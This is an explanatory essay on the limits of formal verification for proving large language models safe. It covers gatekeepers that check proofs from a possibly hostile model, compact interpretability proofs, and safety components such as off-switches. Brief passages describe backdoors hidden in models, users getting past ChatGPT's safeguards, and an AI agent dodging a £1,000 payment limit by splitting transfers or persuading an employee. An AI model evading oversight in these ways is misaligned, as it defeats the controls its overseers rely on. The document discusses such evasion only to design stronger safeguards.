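Current verifiers fall far short of being able to prove a large language model safe. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Mistral AI (October 2026). That is about 7,600 times as many as VGG16, the largest network in the 2025 competition, and about 14 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2.1 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 88 of the largest graphics cards available in that competition, and a verifier would need more memory to store its bounds. Size is only one obstacle, and some of the others would remain even with unlimited computing power.

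### What a proof would have to cover

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, and $H(x,y)$ a rule that equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A proof of safety would have to show that

$$\Pr\big[H(x,y)=1\mid x\big]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal X$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of prompts and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of harm. This chance usually can't be zero. Softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability, so a model that samples from all of them can in principle produce any text. "Never" can be true only if the operator restricts the sampling or blocks some responses.

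The rule $H$ is the hardest part to write down. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a drug dose that helps one patient may kill another. A developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A simple substitute, such as a list of banned phrases, is easy to formalise, but a model can easily satisfy it and still do harm.

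The set $\mathcal X$ is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with access only to the model's outputs must, in the worst case, query every prompt in the set. A verifier that uses the weights can bound many prompts at once by drawing a box around their embeddings, but the box also contains points that match no text, as in the safeNLP benchmark.

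Long responses make the bounds harder to compute, because the model runs once per token and each run depends on the tokens before it. The risk allowed at each token also adds up. If a proof limits the chance that the response turns harmful at any given token to one in a million, the limit for a 10,000-token response is 1%.

Finally, the proof has to apply to the system people use. Donaldson (2026) describes Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL that aims to build formally verified software for running language models. A transformer's next-token calculation is a well-defined mathematical function, so the team has a clear specification. The team wants to prove that a fast program, which stores and reuses earlier results and serves many users at once, still computes that function. Such a proof would partly link the mathematical model to the software in use, though it would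 also have to account for rounding. It would not show that the function is safe, because a program can run a dangerous model correctly.

The table separates the obstacles that unlimited computing would remove from those it would leave.

| Obstacle | With unlimited computing |
|---|---|
| Too many prompts | Removed, because the number of prompts up to a fixed length is finite |
| Long responses | Removed, because a program could follow every continuation up to a fixed length |
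| Loose bounds and too many cases | Removed, because a program could calculate each probability directly |
| Rounding | Removed if the order of operations on the deployed hardware is fixed and known |
| The meaning of "harmful" | Remains |
| The effect of a response on people and things | Remains where the necessary facts are unknown |
| A mismatch with the deployed system | Remains until someone inspects the hardware, settings and connected tools |

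Faster verifiers therefore help only with the first four rows. The other three determine whether the result counts as a proof of safety.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power stations do. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

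For a delivery drone, for example, the world model might describe the drone's mechanics, the buildings and a range of possible winds. The specification might require the drone to stay at least five metres from every building. The verifier would have to show that a proposed flight meets this requirement in every wind in the range.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests mainly because an adversary may search better than the testers did. They cite research showing that someone can hide a backdoor in a model so well that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. They also note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. On a scale of verification methods from 0 to 10, they place ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound limit on the probability of failure at level 9, and they consider only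 levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. They reason that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that a simple machine can check a proof with little computation. They want programs to carry proofs that they follow certain rules, and hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. In their example, a terrorist group tries to make a virus, but chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones each require a proof of safety before operating.

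An AI system can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but a proof guarantees only what its theorem states. The system can still look for harmful actions that the theorem permits.

### Checking outputs instead of weights

Safety proofs can apply to programs other than the language model itself. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for formal verification. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, write programs and find proofs, and the resulting programs would carry out the tasks.

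Omohundro agrees that bounding the behaviour of transformers through their weights is unlikely to be practical, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper. He proposes instead a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The system must submit a proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper releases the action only if the proof is valid.

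This changes what the proof has to cover. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output for a prompt and $S$ the specification. The two approaches have to establish

$$\text{weights: } S(M(x))\text{ for every }x\in\mathcal X,\qquad\qquad \text{output: } S(y)\text{ for the one } y \text{ submitted}$$

The second statement does not mention the model, so the model's size, design and training no longer matter. If the checker is sound and every action has to pass through it, everything it releases meets $S$, even if the model is hostile. Lost coverage here makes the system less useful but not more dangerous, because the gatekeeper blocks safe actions that the model can't prove safe.

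This approach works best for computer code, because code can be specified precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires both versions to behave the same way and rules out certain security flaws in the Rust version. The proof applies to the finished program, regardless of how the language model wrote it.

Until recently, such proofs took too much human work. Donaldson reports that seL4, a verified core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Verifying the system again after adding one feature took about a person-year. Language models can now do much of this work, and their mistakes do little damage because an ordinary program checks each proof. But Donaldson warns that a checker can't catch an error in the specification. He also doesn't expect AI to remove the limits on fully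 automatic verification, since a clever model does not reduce the number of states a verifier has to examine.

### Disagreement about models of the world

A gatekeeper needs a world model whenever the specification concerns consequences. Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that predicting which DNA sequences are harmful is far beyond current science, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. For comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

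Critics also point out that existing proofs cover designs, not outcomes. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check part of the Perseverance rover's landing system. The checks could rule out certain design errors, but not a faulty transistor or a torn parachute during the descent to Mars.

Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as the truth is among the possibilities it allows. For example, it can bound the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. A convex relaxation works the same way, and both can be too loose to prove anything useful. A drone can plan for any wind up to 15 metres per second, but no flight could be proved safe under a model that allows any wind at all. A commenter on her essay asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. No message is provably harmless if the model lets a listener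 react in any way at all, but somebody has to justify excluding any reaction.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest carrying the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan with a proof for $n$ steps succeeds with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the formula gives 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for short plans, and the paper proposes limiting how long a system may act before the verifier checks it again. The formula still requires a trustworthy value for $\epsilon$, which has to come from experience in similar conditions.

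They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can inspect.

In the DNA example, whether safety can be verified depends heavily on the specification. The 2023 paper refers to designs that are "provably safe for humans", and the 2024 paper suggests checking whether a sequence's risk stays below a limit. Both would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing. In his later comment, Omohundro describes a much easier specification, in which the machine makes only the sequences that a biosafety board has permitted. Engineers could plausibly verify that rule. The board, rather than the verifier,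 would then have to judge which sequences are harmful, and the machine couldn't make useful new sequences until the board approved them.

### Is the approach practical?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who raises two broader objections about feasibility. He doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real, highly general system would keep to its original goals, and suspects such a proof would work only for an imaginary system with impossibly large computing resources. He adds that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The gatekeeper avoids much of the first objection because it doesn't predict the system's goals. The second matters less for a login system than for a claim about everything a superintelligence could do.

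Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, and he thinks systems restricted to provable tasks would be uncompetitive. In the comments on Ammann's essay, a critic who attended the workshop behind the 2024 paper calls the agenda "vaporware". Another asks what fraction of economically valuable work has a specification that a checker could use. Nobody in the exchange gives a figure, though it would determine how much a gatekeeper could replace ordinary use of AI. Such specifications exist for parts of code, chip designs and some control tasks, but mostly not for open-ended advice, persuasion or management.

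The critic from the workshop also says that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when the model no longer fits. If the drone's instruments measure a wind of 20 metres per second, the proof for winds up to 15 doesn't apply, and a backup system should land the drone. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both monitoring and a backup.

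Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment alongside other methods. She does not claim that it will certainly succeed or that it covers every risk from AI. The evidence supports her position better than the much stronger claim in the title of the 2023 paper, that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI".

### Compact proofs from understanding a network

Some researchers still want proofs about weights, and try to shorten them by first finding the algorithm that the weights carry out, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

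A simplified model shows how understanding shortens the proof. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are $64^4$ inputs, nearly 16.8 million, and the longest proof simply runs the network on all of them. Suppose a researcher discovers that the attention layer gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it attends to. If the attention score rises by at least $\Delta$ from each number to the next, the largest of $K$ inputs receives an attention weight of at least

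$$a=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

The worst case is that all the other inputs are just one below the largest. Now suppose that attending fully to the largest number puts it ahead of every rival by at least $g$, and attending to another number puts it behind by at most $h$. The margin is then at least

$$a\,g-(1-a)\,h$$

With $K=4$, $\Delta=1$, $g=4$ and $h=2$, the weight $a$ is at least 0.475 and the margin is at least 0.85, so the network is right on every input. The researcher finds $g$ and $h$ by checking a table of $64\times64=4{,}096$ entries, and $\Delta$ from 63 score differences. With ten positions, the same argument gives a lower bound of −0.61 on the margin, which proves nothing, even if the network never makes a mistake. The bound is loose because the short proof uses worst-case values for details that would be checked in the long one.

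The team compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations of how it works led to tighter limits. The length of a proof and the tightness of its limit can therefore be used to test an explanation, because a plausible explanation that leaves out an important part of the network will give a long proof or a loose limit.

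The part of the weights that the explanation leaves over blocks scaling. Suppose this remainder is a 64 × 64 table of random entries, each 0.1 or −0.1. A short proof can't examine the entries one by one, so it may use a single number, the spectral norm, to limit the effect of the whole table. Here that limit is about 1.6, or 16 times the size of any entry. If the network applies two such tables in a row, the combined limit is about 2.6, while a typical entry of the product is only 0.08, a ratio of 32. Each further table roughly doubles the ratio. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues identify the build-up of such structureless errors as a key challenge.

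Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to another task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Nobody has an explanation of a language model that is anywhere near complete enough to start such a proof, and a language model's task has no simple formula for the right answer.

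### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and reads text one token at a time. Each token moves it between states, and each move has a weight. The weights are multiplied along each possible path, and the results are combined into a value for the text. Computer scientists have long had methods for comparing and checking automata.

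The conversion has two steps. It first rewrites attention as a recurrent calculation, which keeps a running total of the attention weights and a running average of the values. (The published version divides by the total twice, but removing the second division corrects it.) It then records the model's output for every combination of a beginning $p$ and an ending $s$ in a table called a Hankel matrix:

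$$H[p,s]=f(ps)$$

The rank of the full table equals the smallest number of states an automaton needs to compute $f$. For example, if $f$ halves with each token, every entry is the product of a number for the beginning and a number for the ending, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough. For more complicated functions, the method approximates $f$ by keeping only the most important part of the table.

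The table quickly becomes too large to manage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion beginnings of up to two tokens and as many such endings, so the table has more than $6\times10^{18}$ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been able to test the method on real transformers because its computational requirements grow exponentially.

The theory also covers only a single attention layer. The recurrent calculation requires the last token's query vector from the start. In the one-layer model, that vector depends only on the last token, so a program could keep a separate calculation for each token in the vocabulary. In a deeper network, the vector depends on the whole text, so this workaround fails.

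Even a successful conversion might not give a useful safety guarantee. The proposal includes a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a given automaton, with distance defined as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the automaton never produces harmful text, the model can still produce it with a probability of up to $\varepsilon/2$, or one response in 200 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The test is also supposed to accept every distance below $\varepsilon$ and reject every distance above it, but no test with a limited number of samples can do this when the distance is extremely close to $\varepsilon$.

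### What certifying bodies and developers rely on

Existing guidance, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on machine learning in aviation, treats formal verification as one source of evidence among several. The paper's second issue (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks an applicant to define the conditions in which the system will operate, control data quality, and show that the trained model is stable throughout those conditions and robust in adverse ones.

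The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. It describes a methodology, so a developer who follows it must still choose and justify the property and the region. Readers therefore can't tell what was proved about a network just from knowing that it was assessed under this standard.

For large language models, developers rely mainly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that checks before release relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of 2025 likewise based its argument on behavioural tests, limits on what its models could do, and monitoring. Such a report can give good reasons for releasing a model, but developers should not describe its conclusions as "proved" in the sense used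 in formal verification.

### Proving a small part and testing the rest

A more realistic use of formal methods is to verify a small component meant to stop a model from causing serious harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest remote off-switches, limits on where hardware can run, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest computers that nobody can access without valid credentials. Each component has a precise task and can be small enough to verify.

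The wording of the property still needs care. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a verified program that refuses any transfer above £1,000 without human approval. Even if the proof is correct, the agent can send £50,000 in 50 transfers. A limit on the daily total would prevent this. The program must also control every route to the harm, since the agent could otherwise persuade an employee to make the payment. Finally, the hardware has to behave as the proof assumes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

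A proof can also state exactly what it needs from a part that nobody can verify. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs

$$20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=50\text{ metres}$$

to stop. The controller brakes as soon as a neural network estimates the distance at 52 metres or less. If the network never overestimates the distance by more than two metres, an engineer can prove that the car stops in time without analysing the network's weights.

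Testing must then establish how accurate the network is. If its estimates stay within two metres throughout 3,000 independent test approaches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of approaches with a larger error is 0.1%. Together with the proof, this puts the same limit on the share of approaches that end in a collision, as long as the test conditions match those on the road and the brakes perform as assumed. That limit is far too high for ordinary driving. The proof already covers the controller, so more evidence is needed on the distance estimates and the brakes.

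The same division is harder for a chatbot, because its words can do the harm. A verified component can keep a model from making a payment or opening a door, and it can enforce a precise rule about text, such as never printing a stored password verbatim. Stopping the model from revealing the password indirectly or giving bad medical advice requires interpreting what the text means, which would take another large network that nobody can verify.
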